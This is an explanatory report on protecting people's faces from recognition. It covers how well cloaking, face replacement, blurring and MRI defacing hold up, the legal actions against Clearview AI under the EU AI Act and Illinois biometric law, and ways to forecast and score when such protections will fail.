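### Hiding identity while keeping the picture useful

People replace a face instead of masking it to preserve the expression or the direction of gaze, or to keep the picture looking normal. Wei and colleagues (2026) measured what twelve cloaking and replacement methods keep and hide. They compared each altered face with its own original, using three recognizers together at a 0.1% false match rate, and asked 22 people to judge a sample of the pairs. Five of the methods show the range of results.

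| Method | Hidden from the recognizers | People who saw the same person | Traits that people judged unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIAGAN (replaces the face) | 95.9% | 11% | 16% |
| TIP-IM (cloak) | 93.0% | 91% | 86% |
| G²Face (replaces the face) | 1.0% | 61% | 72% |
| WeakenDiff (redraws the face) | 0.1% | 80% | 82% |
| Adv-Makeup (adds eye make-up) | 0.0% | 98% | 97% |

Of the twelve methods, only CIAGAN hid the person from most human judges, and it changed nearly everything else about them. No method got fewer than half "same person" verdicts while keeping more than 70% of the traits (age, sex, ethnicity and expression). Methods that redraw the skin also tend to destroy the tiny colour changes that software uses to measure a pulse from video, which rules them out for remote medicine.

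The study ranks methods by the harmonic mean of five scores, which is low if any one score is near zero. Adv-Makeup has an ordinary average of 0.67 but a harmonic mean of 0.06, because it hides almost nobody. TIP-IM ranks first with 0.61. The ranking is a sensible summary of usefulness in 2026 but a poor guide to how long protection will last, because TIP-IM is a cloak.

One face replacement method can both hide identity better and preserve emotion better than another. Celona and colleagues compared nine methods by how similar FaceNet found the new face to the old one and how often a classifier read the same emotion in both. FALCO, which tries to preserve traits, had a similarity of 0.48 and kept the emotion 59% of the time. RiDDLE had a similarity of 0.03 and kept the emotion 68% of the time, though it shifted skin colour more.

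G²Face's 1% seems to contradict the previous table, where it hid about 99% of faces. The choice of comparison photograph can't be the main reason. The 2026 study compared each output with the original of the same photograph, which is an easier match than the other photograph of the person that Labarbarie and colleagues used. But Labarbarie and colleagues also compared G²Face's output with its own originals, on a separate set of celebrity portraits, and found an average ArcFace similarity of 0.04. The privacy score in the 2026 study corresponds to a similarity of about 0.58. The two groups seem to have got very different faces from the same method, perhaps because they used different settings or source images. Anyone relying on a replacement method should test it on the pictures they intend to publish.

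### Matching head scans to photographs

An MRI scan of the head records the surface of the face as well as the brain, and researchers share thousands of such scans with the names removed. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack, 2024) describes a 2019 experiment in which researchers rebuilt the faces of 84 volunteers from their scans and trained Microsoft's commercial face recognizer on the results. The recognizer matched photographs of the volunteers to the correct scan for 70 of the 84. In a 2021 follow-up, an updated recognizer did so for 97% of 157 people.

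Face-removal programs sharply reduce the match rate. The 2021 follow-up found rates of 3% to 10% after removal. In *Comparing de-facing software MiDeFace and mri_reface according to privacy protection*, Schwarz, Prakaashana and colleagues (2025) matched 203 of 207 people from untouched scans, but only 17 after one such program and 24 after another. The remaining matches in the 2021 study came mostly from scans where the program had left part of the face. Filling the gaps with an average face, which holds no information about the person, raised the rates to between 28% and 38% without any improvement in the recognizer.

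Freely downloadable software packages are weaker, but they still matched 58% to 59% of 182 people to their unaltered scans in *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants* (Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues, 2025).

All these experiments start with a photograph of someone and look for their scan in a small set. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* notes that starting from an unknown scan and searching the whole population is much harder. Jwa and colleagues estimated how the match rate falls as the number of candidates grows. They simulated people as lists of 1,000 random numbers and added enough noise to reproduce the 2021 match rates for 157 people.

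| Candidates | Face removed | Face removed, gaps filled in |
|---|---|---|
| 157 | 9.6% | 37.6% |
| 6,500 | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| 70,000 | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 865,000 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

The smallest of the larger groups represents women of one age band and ethnicity in the Pittsburgh area, so a searcher who knows those few facts about a person can narrow the candidates to a group near the top of the table. The simulation probably also understates the danger to some people, because it gives everyone the same amount of noise, whereas the real 10% came mostly from a few people whose faces were still partly visible. A larger pool of candidates would protect those people much less than the table implies.

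### Bodies, clothes and surroundings

The work described so far concerns only the face. McPherson and colleagues describe a study by Oh and colleagues, also from 2016, that recognized people with obscured faces in social media albums by their bodies and the context, linking several pictures of the same person. According to Wei and colleagues' survey, body shape and gait can also identify someone in video, and they call face de-identification one component of hiding a person.

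People who know the subject are a further risk. Studies that McPherson and colleagues cite found that viewers could still recognize some famous people in blurred or pixelated footage, and more often in moving clips than in stills. In *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* (Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie, 2016), Facebook's detector still found 37% of faces under the heaviest blur, 21% behind black censor bars and 2% behind white ones. Detection could lead to identification because Facebook could, at the time, prompt the uploader's friends to tag a face that its software had found but couldn't name. A friend who remembered the event could identify the person even with the face hidden.

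### Ranking these protections by expected durability

A workable rule is to rank a protection by how much of the published picture still depends on the person's face. The best way to measure this is to train a recognizer on images altered by that protection, because an ordinary recognizer might fail only because it wasn't trained on that kind of blur, even if the face is still identifiable.

| Protection, longest-lasting first | What is left of the face | What would end it |
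|---|---|---|
| Solid mask over the whole head | Nothing | Other clues in the picture |
| New head painted from the surroundings | Pose and a few positions | Other clues, or a leak through the positions |
| New face made from an encoding of the old one, with no way back | Unknown until someone trains on it | A recognizer trained on the output |
| New face that a key can reverse | Most of it, locked | A lost key, or the same training |
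| Coarse pixelation | A few dozen averages or fewer | Training on pixelated pictures |
| Blur, fine pixelation, scrambled JPEG data | Nearly all of it | Networks from 2016 to 2019 already did |

G²Face belongs at the bottom because the original faces can be recovered without a key, even though the replacement faces look realistic. A single good experiment could change the order of the middle rows.

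Poor coverage is the most common reason a usually stronger method protects less than a weaker one. A mask that slips for a few frames of a video, or a program that leaves an ear and half a jaw on a scan, protects that person less than careful pixelation would. Masking also helps less when there are few candidates, since height and a jacket may be enough to identify someone if only four people were in the room. Even a perfect mask gives little protection if the unmasked photograph is also online, where anyone can match the background.

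Some data can identify a person without showing the face. For head scans, *Multisite Comparison of MRI Defacing Software Across Multiple Cohorts* considers deleting everything except the brain the safest option. But *Modified MRI Anonymization (De-Facing) for Improved MEG Coregistration* notes that the folds of the brain are probably distinctive too, so someone with another scan of the same person could match the two even if neither shows the face.

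## Judging protections that depend on law or limited access

Masking a face in one photo does not protect an unmasked copy that a friend has posted. Rules and barriers that limit who may collect or search photos can cover that copy too, because they restrict the searcher rather than change the photos. How long they last depends mainly on the searcher's costs and on the people who enforce the rules.

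### The old difficulty of finding a stranger by face

For most of the history of photography, putting a name to a stranger's picture meant showing it to people until someone recognized the face. That difficulty protected privacy, but nobody designed it or was responsible for maintaining it. In the Seventh Circuit's *In re Clearview AI* (2026), a US federal appeals court opinion, Judge Hamilton describes the kind of search that replaced this process. A Clearview search returns the other photographs of a person in the company's database, with links to the websites they came from. The photographs and links can reveal the person's name, relationships, and political and religious affiliations.

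Clearview had about 3 billion pictures in 2020 and now claims more than 70 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. A gallery this large contains many more lookalikes, so it would be much less useful without better recognizers. Computing power is no longer a serious obstacle, because a hundred consumer graphics cards from 2020 would process 70 billion aligned faces in about six days. Collecting the pictures is still expensive, but a search service spreads that cost over all its customers.

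According to the Federation's report, 10% of US police departments use face recognition. New York's police made 2,878 arrests with its help in their first five years of using it. In July 2026, Techdirt covered a leaked list of tools available across the US immigration enforcement agency, including apps that identify people by face. The difficulty of identifying someone by face now protects mainly people who have no named pictures in any gallery and people whom the camera captured poorly. Better recognizers will shrink the second group, and only a rule or the withdrawal of a search service could make searching hard again.

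### Platform bans on scraping

Social networks forbid automated copying in their terms and try to block it, but this didn't stop Clearview from building its gallery. The Seventh Circuit notes that the people who sued the company accused it only of scraping and analysing photographs that were already public, not of hacking or of tricking anyone into granting access.

Better recognizers make partial blocking less useful because a searcher needs fewer pictures of each person. By 2018, Microsoft's program needed only one portrait per person to rank the right person first in over 99% of searches. As with cloaks, a single failure can be enough. If a woman has twenty public pictures and each copying attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one picture gets copied is about 88% when the platform stops 90% of attempts, and about 18% when it stops 99%. Real blocking often shuts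 a scraper out of a whole profile, so the true chance could be lower, but she can't find out.

Restricting an account to friends is a stronger protection because a scraper without access never receives the picture. The user has to restrict the account before posting, since the restriction can't affect copies already made, and it doesn't stop a friend from reposting the picture.

### What a legal ban depends on

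A legal ban deters a searcher who expects to lose more than the search is worth. A rough way to write the expected loss is

expected loss = chance of detection × chance that a court upholds the penalty × amount the authority can collect

If a ban carries a €20 million fine, but the chances of detection and of losing in court are each 50% and only €2 million could be collected, the expected loss from breaking it is €0.5 million. This figure doesn't depend on the recognizer's error rate, so a ban, unlike a cloak, doesn't become less effective just because the software improves. Progress can still weaken a ban indirectly, because a more accurate search is worth more to the person breaking the rule, and cheap software creates many small offenders, who are harder to detect than one large company.

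### The EU ban on scraping for face databases

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that build or enlarge face recognition databases by copying face pictures indiscriminately from websites or security cameras. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis from a US think tank, breaks the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

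- someone sells the system, puts it into service for this purpose or uses it
- the system creates or expands a face recognition database
- it uses AI to scrape without targeting particular people
- the pictures come from the internet or from camera footage

The ban has no exception for the police. The maximum fine is €35 million, or more for large companies, according to *Chapter XII*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act's penalty rules.

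The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to any database that can be used for face recognition, even if it has other purposes. Better recognizers therefore widen the ban in principle, since a collection of small or blurred faces that was useless for searching in 2018 may be searchable now. But they also make one of its exclusions more useful, because the ban doesn't cover scraping images of specific people or predefined groups. A searcher with a list of 5,000 names once needed many pictures of each person and may now need only one or two.

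The Future of Privacy Forum also points to a possible gap for databases that existed before the ban. The Act prohibits building or expanding them by scraping, but it doesn't seem to stop police from searching one that already exists, and it is unclear whether European police may use a database built abroad. Other EU law partly closes this gap. The Commission sees no legal basis for untargeted face scraping under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and it doesn't treat posting a picture on social media as consent. Separate rules let police use biometric data only where strictly necessary.

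The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. Enforcement of the Act's prohibitions is only beginning. In September, Denmark's digital agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections, which covered telemarketing among other industries.

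### Illinois's biometric privacy law

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 regulates the collection, possession, disclosure and sale of face scans and other biometric identifiers. It is unusually strong because individuals can sue. A company owes up to $1,000 for a negligent violation and up to $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Scanning a face without permission can break the law even if the software fails to match the face, so improving accuracy gives companies no new defence.

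The settlements have been big enough to matter to large companies. Facebook settled for $650 million, Google for $100 million, TikTok for $92 million and Snap for $35 million.

The law has since become weaker. In 2024 Illinois limited each person to one recovery, however many scans a company made. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that on 1 April 2026 the appeals court applied this limit to cases already pending when the amendment passed. If a company analysed fifty photographs of one person and a court counted each as a negligent violation, the maximum award would have been $50,000 before the change and is now $1,000. The same ruling leaves the award to the judge's discretion, according to Reed Smith's *Seventh Circuit confirms retroactive application of BIPA's 2024 amendment*.

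### The actions against Clearview AI

| Authority or case | Date | Penalty or terms |
|---|---|---|
| Italian data protection authority | February 2022 | €20 million fine, a ban on further collection and an order to erase data on people in Italy |
| UK Information Commissioner | May 2022 | £7.5 million fine and an enforcement notice |
| American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Illinois | May 2022 | Settlement barring most private customers, with an opt-out for Illinois residents |
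| Greek data protection authority | July 2022 | €20 million fine |
| French data protection authority | October 2022 | €20 million fine |
| Dutch data protection authority | September 2024 | €30 million fine |
| US class action | Approved March 2025 | Stake of 23% in the company; an appeals court cancelled the approval in July 2026 |

Clearview does not appear to have paid any of the four EU fines. In *60 miliard tváří*, a 2026 article for the Czech site Lupa.cz, Vlačihová calls the case a test of Europe's tools for enforcing the GDPR and thinks the test is going badly. The privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company in October 2025, according to the blog Signal Census.

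The UK fine is still in the courts, and the argument so far has been about jurisdiction. A lower tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no power over a US company serving foreign police. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The judges held that "behavioural monitoring", which brings a foreign company under the law, includes automatically collecting and sorting data for possible later use, even with no human watching. They also held that the law covers a company whose processing relates to monitoring by its customers.

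Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, lists the three questions before the court: whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK, whether its work relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether serving foreign states exempts it. Nobody had reported a judgment by early December. If the Commissioner wins, the case returns to the lower tribunal, which has yet to decide whether the fine was justified. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that Clearview also argues an order to delete data could end its business. This may be partly because it would be hard to pick out UK residents among billions of faces.

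Even a regulator that wins may collect little. The retired judge who mediated the US class action attested that Clearview couldn't pay a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars. The five European fines in the table total about €90 million plus £7.5 million, and the company was valued at roughly $225 million in January 2024. More fines of this size would add little pressure.

The class members therefore agreed to take a stake in the company, worth an estimated $52 million. A coalition of states called the settlement unfair because it didn't require Clearview to stop any of its practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025). The Seventh Circuit rejected that objection but cancelled the settlement's approval because nobody had represented people outside the four favoured states when the lawyers divided the money. It also said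 the objectors hadn't identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate. A California case may test whether those practices are illegal, and its jury trial is set for 1 March 2027, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*.

Legal pressure has worked better where Clearview wanted to keep operating. The company once sold to private companies, but by the time of the ACLU settlement, if not earlier, it sold only to government agencies and their contractors. When other states passed biometric laws, it either extended its opt-out to their residents, as in California and Virginia, or stopped doing business there. Better recognition should make opt-outs more thorough, because a company presumably has to search for a person's face to find the pictures it must remove.

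### Rules that rest on error rates

Some restrictions on face recognition are based on its mistakes. As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US, mostly of Black people, that followed a false match. US regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition in its stores, citing poor safeguards and false alarms that were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

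If error rates halve every two years, as the Federation reports for some tests with cooperative subjects, they fall to less than a fifth in five years. A company in Rite Aid's position could then argue that its ban is no longer justified, but that argument would be incomplete because Rite Aid also trained its staff badly, used poor photographs and placed the system mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. Mistakes can also increase despite lower error rates if the number of searches grows. If 10,000 searches with a 1% rate of false leads become 40,000 searches with a 0.5% rate, false leads double from 100 to 200.

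Requiring a person to check every match also protects less as software improves. The Federation points out that the software is often more accurate than people and that its remaining errors occur in difficult cases, where the reviewer may be unable to correct them.

A legislator who wants a lasting rule should base it on the intrusion of being identified. For someone hiding from a stalker or a hostile government, the harm comes from a correct match, which becomes more likely as error rates fall. The AI Act's ban takes this approach, since its stated reasons are mass surveillance and the loss of anonymity.

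### Whether only legislation can protect people

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded in 2021 that users' only hope was legislation restricting face recognition, because nobody can improve a cloak once a scraper has the picture. Wenger and colleagues found few such laws at the time. But a law can't retrieve copies either, so Clearview's billions of pictures, the withdrawn training collections and the downloaded recognizers will still exist after any law passes.

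A law can still protect people whose photographs have already been scraped, because each search is a new act that the law can forbid. A law passed in 2028 can forbid a search in 2030 of a picture scraped in 2020. The ACLU settlement didn't remove Clearview's pictures, but it closed the database to most private customers. Legal limits on searches work best against large galleries, because their operators need paying customers, staff and servers, all of which a court can reach.

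Authorities can also order a company to delete data, as Italy did, but outsiders can hardly verify that a company abroad has complied. Clearview's warning about its business suggests that a deletion order would hurt it more than a fine it can't pay.

These replies don't help much against a private person with a downloaded recognizer and a few hundred saved pictures, since nobody else sees the search. They are also weak against a foreign intelligence service or a government that exempts its own agencies. Against those searchers, not posting a picture, or covering the face in it with a solid mask, protects better than any law. The word "only" in the argument for legislation is therefore too strong, although the argument holds for people whose clear photographs are already in someone's gallery.

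Legislators can also weaken a protection after people have relied on it. Someone who posted pictures in 2020 because Illinois law exposed companies to damages for every scan has since lost most of that deterrent, and a future legislature could restore it or remove the rest.

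## Estimating when a protection will fail

Nobody can say when a legislature will next weaken a privacy law. The failure of a blur or a cloak is a little easier to estimate, because a publisher can test the pictures before releasing them and look up how similar protections have fared. The estimate takes five steps:

1. Describe the failure precisely enough for a stranger to check whether it has happened.
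2. Decide how many years the protection has to last.
3. Test the protection on the recognizers that exist today.
4. Estimate when someone will have a recognizer that defeats it.
5. Estimate how much longer the searcher in question will need to get that recognizer.

### Describing the failure

A forecast that a blur "will stop working by 2040" is of little use, because two people could read the same experiment in 2040 and disagree about whether it had come true. Encryption specialists face the same problem when they estimate how soon quantum computers could break much of the encryption that protects internet traffic. Since 2019, an annual survey has asked experts the same question each year. It asks how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer that can factor a 2048-bit number, of the kind used in RSA encryption, in under 24 hours (Ivezic, 2026, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report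 2025*).

An equally checkable forecast for a blur might be that, by the end of 2046, someone will publish a test in which software that anyone can download or pay to use ranks the right person first in at least 10% of searches. The test must use at least 500 faces, each at least 20 pixels wide and blurred the same way as the released pictures. The software must search a gallery of 1,000 people with five clear photographs each. Volunteers can supply the faces, so nobody has to identify anyone in the released pictures.

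A forecast of a precisely defined event can still be too narrow to show when a protection will fail. Ivezic objects that the survey leaves out elliptic-curve encryption, which secures much of the web and would take roughly half as many quantum bits to break as the encryption the survey covers. An organization that relies on elliptic-curve encryption could therefore be exposed before the event in the survey happens. Similarly, a forecast about face recognizers would miss the risk that a friend could identify someone by their jacket.

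A published test also gives only the latest possible date of failure, since a company or an intelligence agency may have defeated the protection earlier without disclosing it. Most of the 22 experts who answered the survey's question about secret research thought it could shift the date by two years or more.

### The encryption inequality, adapted to photographs

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, set out the problem for organizations that depend on encryption. The rule that carries Mosca's name says they should worry if

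*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and *z* is the number of years until someone can break it. Suppose these are 10, 5 and 12. Data encrypted at the end of the changeover, in year 5, must stay secret until year 15, but the encryption breaks in year 12.

The middle term is there because an organization keeps using the old encryption until the changeover ends. A published photograph has no changeover, because nobody can replace the blur on copies that other people hold. Its protection therefore falls short if

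*x* > *z*, where *z* = years until a capable recognizer exists + years until the searcher has it

If a face needs 20 years of protection, a capable recognizer appears after 12 years and the searcher gets it two years later, the face is exposed for the last six years. The time it takes to replace a protection still matters to an organization that keeps publishing pictures. If it needs three years to replace its blurring software, the pictures it releases at the end of the third year need protection until year 23.

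Aging shortens *x* less than one might hope, because the searcher's gallery may contain a portrait from the year of release.

### Testing the protection today

The test should prepare the pictures as a real search system would, and it should include a recognizer trained on faces with the same protection. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Hanisch, Todt and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of such training using pictures of 1,000 celebrities. The ready-made recognizers it tried each identified fewer than 30% of the blurred pictures, but an ArcFace network trained on blurred pictures of 9,000 other people identified over 60%. The same kind of training didn't help against CIAGAN, which replaces the face, and identification stayed below 30%.

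Testers should also keep a separate count of pictures in which the detector finds no face. Parlayıcı and colleagues score these as successes for the cloak. That is correct for a system running today, but a better detector may find the face later, so those successes could disappear even if the recognizer stays the same.

### Extending a trend

Extending the fall in error rates on a benchmark such as NIST's is the most obvious way to estimate when a protection will fail, but also the easiest to misuse, because those error rates come from unaltered photographs. The network that Hanisch and colleagues trained on blurred faces identified more than twice the share of blurred faces that its ordinary counterpart did, though the two designs were about equally accurate on clear faces. A chart of benchmark accuracy would have missed this improvement. Eigenfaces, a much older technique, was the least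 accurate on clear faces but beat most of the other recognizers on blurred ones.

Blur stops protecting faces as soon as someone trains a good enough network on blurred faces. The 13-month halving time for mugshot errors doesn't measure when that will happen, so it can't be used to estimate when blur will fail.

A trend is worth extending if it comes from running the protected files themselves through recognizers in order of release. Even then, it may rest on very few points. In the ImageNet test by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, a straight line through the results for the December 2015 and May 2018 models predicts 66% accuracy on altered pictures for May 2019, but the model from that month reached 26%. A searcher can keep using the older model, so the forecaster should plot the highest accuracy reached so far, which never falls.

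Benchmark trends are directly relevant when only poor picture quality protects a face. For example, an unaltered face 20 pixels wide in the background of a street scene becomes easier to identify as recognition of tiny faces improves.

### Looking at how long similar protections lasted

A forecaster can also count how often protections of the same kind have failed. If researchers had followed ten methods for a combined 60 years and broken three of them, the yearly chance of failure would be 3/60, or 5%. No such record exists for face protections, and the available counts are hard to turn into a rate. *Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2022) found that 11 of 15 face anonymization methods were at least partly reversible. The yearly chance of failure would be about 36% if each method had been three years old, and about 12% if each had been ten years old. If the flaws were there from the start,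 the methods never worked and a yearly rate does not apply. "Partly reversible" is also a looser standard for failure than identifying people at a stated rate.

Published research can make protections look weaker or stronger than they are. Researchers have more reason to publish an attack that worked than one that failed, which makes protections look weaker. Methods can also look durable only because nobody has attacked them.

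Protections can also fail together. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes experiments in which publicly available, general-purpose image-editing models removed many kinds of protective change from pictures when given a short text instruction. Larger and more advanced models did this better. Because one such model can defeat many cloaks, ten cloaks surviving for three years is much weaker evidence that cloaks last than ten independent survivals would be. These results apply to small pixel changes and provide little evidence about masks.

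### Asking experts

In the latest round of the encryption survey, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, 26 experts put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at 28% to 49% within 10 years and 51% to 70% within 15. The experts chose from bands of probability, so each range runs from the average of the bands' low ends to the average of their high ends.

These answers imply a yearly chance of about 3% to 7% in the first decade and about 7% to 10% in the following five years. The experts evidently expect the yearly risk to grow, which a forecast with a constant rate leaves out.

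Expert estimates can change quickly. A year earlier, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) gave a ten-year range of 19% to 34%. Ivezic doubts that all of the jump was a real change of opinion, because the panel had shrunk from 37 people in 2023 to 26 and the middle answer covered 30% to 70%. The panel also had no members based in China.

The estimates can also be out of date by the time they are published. In 2019, researchers estimated that breaking RSA would take 20 million quantum bits. A paper in May 2025 brought that below one million. Another, which appeared around the time of the survey's release and after the experts had answered, brought it below 100,000 under aggressive assumptions. Forecasters can make a similar mistake with face recognition if they consider only how good recognizers will become and overlook that a new training method may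 make an existing recognizer good enough to defeat a protection.

Anyone who asks experts when a face protection will fail should give them all the same definition of failure and ask for the probability that it will happen by each of several dates. The panel should include people who break protections as well as people who build them.

### Working out what information is left

Checking what information the published picture still contains is the method that relies least on guesses about the future. For example, if two neighbouring pixels have values of 100 and 140, a blur that mixes 75% of each pixel with 25% of its neighbour turns them into 110 and 130. Anyone who knows the mixture can solve two equations to recover 100 and 140. Pixelation turns both into 120, and no calculation can recover the original values from that, because they could have been 100 and 140, 80 and 160, or 120 and 120.

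*Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a blur calculated with full precision never gives two different faces the same result, so it leaves people exactly as distinguishable as before. A solid mask makes everyone identical. Pixelation either leaves two people as distinguishable as they were or makes them harder to tell apart.

To avoid identifying real people, researchers tested methods of reading obscured images on digits and number plates. They searched for a clear picture that would produce the published one when blurred, then gave it to software trained on clear digits. This raised accuracy on heavily blurred handwritten digits from 12.9% to 58.8%, but accuracy on digits reduced to 4 by 4 blocks was 23.5% before and 23.4% after. Software trained on the pixelated digits did much better, reading 83.5% of the handwritten ones and 55.1% of digits from photographs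 of house numbers, where guessing would give 10%.

This kind of reasoning can make a blur look weaker than it is. Real software rounds its results, so if the mixture in the example were 55% and 45%, a rounding error of half a unit could make the recovered values wrong by 5 units. A heavy blur over many pixels magnifies errors much more. Mahloujifar and colleagues' reversal also assumed that the searcher knew the blurring program and its settings.

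The method can also make pixelation look stronger than it is, because a video may show the same face in many frames, with the blocks falling in different places. The results for digits don't show how well pixelation would protect faces, since sixteen blocks may be enough to tell ten digits apart but not a million people. The method shows whether better software could ever defeat the protection, but a forecaster also needs a yearly rate of improvement to estimate when that would happen.

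### Street images released in 2026

Suppose an organization releases street images in 2026 with the faces blurred, and wants the blurring to prevent recognition for 20 years. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data* (Buettner, Azer and Flohr, 2026) tested blurring software made for such images. An ArcFace recognizer tried to match 1,361 blurred faces, each at least 20 pixels wide, to galleries that held the unblurred original of each.

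The recognizer found the right original for 46 faces. Half of those matches came from 26 faces that the software had failed to blur. It matched 23 of the 1,335 blurred faces, or 1.7%. Replacing many of the blurred faces with synthetic ones raised the total to 87 matches, and a much lighter blur let the recognizer match about half of the faces.

At that miss rate, a release of a million faces would leave about 19,000 unblurred. Those faces are unprotected from the first day, so the organization has to find them before it publishes. The forecast applies only to the blurred faces.

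A match rate of 1.7% is well below the 10% in the failure event. But Buettner and colleagues didn't test software trained to undo the blur, and Hanisch and colleagues' result on portraits suggests that training could raise the rate a great deal. Street faces are smaller, so the portraits may overstate the danger. The blur may already have failed, and the calculation needs a term for that:

chance of lasting = (1 − *q*) × (1 − *h*)^(*x* − *L*)

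Here *q* is the chance that a capable recognizer already exists, *h* is the yearly chance that one appears, *x* is the number of years needed, and *L* is the searcher's lag in years. The values below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for this blur.

In the simplest case, *q* and *L* are zero. If the yearly chance of failure is 5%, the chance that the blur still works for the whole release is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the yearly chance is 10%, it is 12%. One method that defeats this blur will threaten all the faces together, so 36% is not the share of faces that will stay hidden.

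| Change to the simplest case, with *h* at 5% | Chance of lasting 20 years |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Yearly chance of 2% | 67% |
| Yearly chance of 10% | 12% |
| Searcher lags by 2 years | 40% |
| Searcher lags by 5 years | 46% |
| 50% chance that the blur has already failed | 18% |
| 80% chance that the blur has already failed | 7% |

The yearly chance matters most. Varying it between 2% and 10% changes the answer by 55 percentage points, while a five-year lag changes it by 10. The chance that the blur has already failed comes second, at 29 points, but it is the one the organization can test in 2026. It can blur volunteers' faces in the same way, train a recognizer on such pictures and see whether it passes 10%. If it does, the blur has already failed and the yearly chance no longer matters.

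Until someone runs that test, a 60% chance that the blur has already failed seems reasonable, given the results on portraits. With a 5% yearly chance of failure and a two-year lag, the blur then has about a 16% chance of lasting until 2046. Even the simplest case fails the inequality, because at 5% a year the chance of failure passes one half after 13.5 years, less than the 20 years needed.

For the organization to be 90% sure that the blur will last 20 years, its yearly chance of failure would have to be at most about 0.5%, even assuming it hasn't already failed. Nothing in the record of blurring supports a rate that low. Covering the faces with a solid colour is better, because nobody could then recover them by combining successive frames. Buettner and colleagues' software already does this with number plates. However, it makes the images less useful for training driving software, which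 needs to detect which way people are facing.

### Allowing for faster AI-driven research

Past protections failed at a time when people did nearly all the research, but AI now does a growing share of it. Chatham House's *Quantum poses the next big cybersecurity threat. Urgent preparation is needed* (2026) reports that recent AI advances have raised concerns about widely used encryption systems. Attacks on face protections are easier to automate, because a program can alter pictures, train a network on them and score the result without waiting for a laboratory or a human judge.

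One way to allow for this is to count years of research instead of calendar years. If AI doubles the pace of research from 2031, the 20 years to 2046 contain 35 years of research at the old pace. If the blur has a 5% chance of failing in each year of research, its chance of lasting until 2046 falls from 36% to 17%. The doubling is a guess. Collecting photographs may limit the pace more than ideas do, which would make the speed-up smaller.

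Nobody knows the speed-up, so it is better to spread the estimate over several rates than to pick a single new one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to a yearly failure rate of 5%, a 25% chance to 2% and a 25% chance to 20%. Compared with using the 5% rate alone, the chance of lasting 20 years hardly changes, at 35%, because the 2% case offsets the 20% case. But the chance of failure within the first five years rises from 23% to 31%. Fast research therefore matters more to someone who needs only a few years of protection than the 20-year figure suggests.

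AI-driven research also helps people who design protections, but for pictures already released, a faster pace can only bring the failure date forward.

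## Checking forecasts against what happened

The blurred street images have an estimated 16% chance of staying protected until 2046. That figure rests partly on a guessed 5% yearly chance of failure, and nobody will know for twenty years whether the guess was good. Forecasters can test their methods sooner by making shorter-term forecasts and comparing them with what happens. They can also run a backtest, which means applying the method to old data and comparing its answer with what happened next.

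### Keeping score

To score a forecast, someone needs a yes-or-no question with a date, a probability that the forecaster wrote down beforehand, and an agreed way to settle the answer. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. For yes-or-no questions it is

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

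The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

In this invented example, two forecasters in 2026 estimate the chance that a published test will defeat each of four protections by the end of 2030.

| Protection | Defeated by 2030? | Cautious forecast | Squared error | Bold forecast | Squared error |
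|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| B | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| C | No | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| D | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 5% | 0.9025 |
| Average | | | 0.158 | | 0.228 |

The bold forecaster was closer to the truth on three of the four questions but still scored worse, because the penalty for being nearly certain and wrong about D outweighed the gains on the other three. Exaggerating also worsens the score on average. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, where lower is better. Saying 95% instead raises the expected score to about 0.27.

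A score means little without a simple baseline to compare it with. If six in ten earlier protections of the same kind had failed within four years, anyone could answer 60% to all four questions without looking at the protections. Those answers would score 0.21 here, which is better than the bold forecaster's score but worse than the cautious one's.

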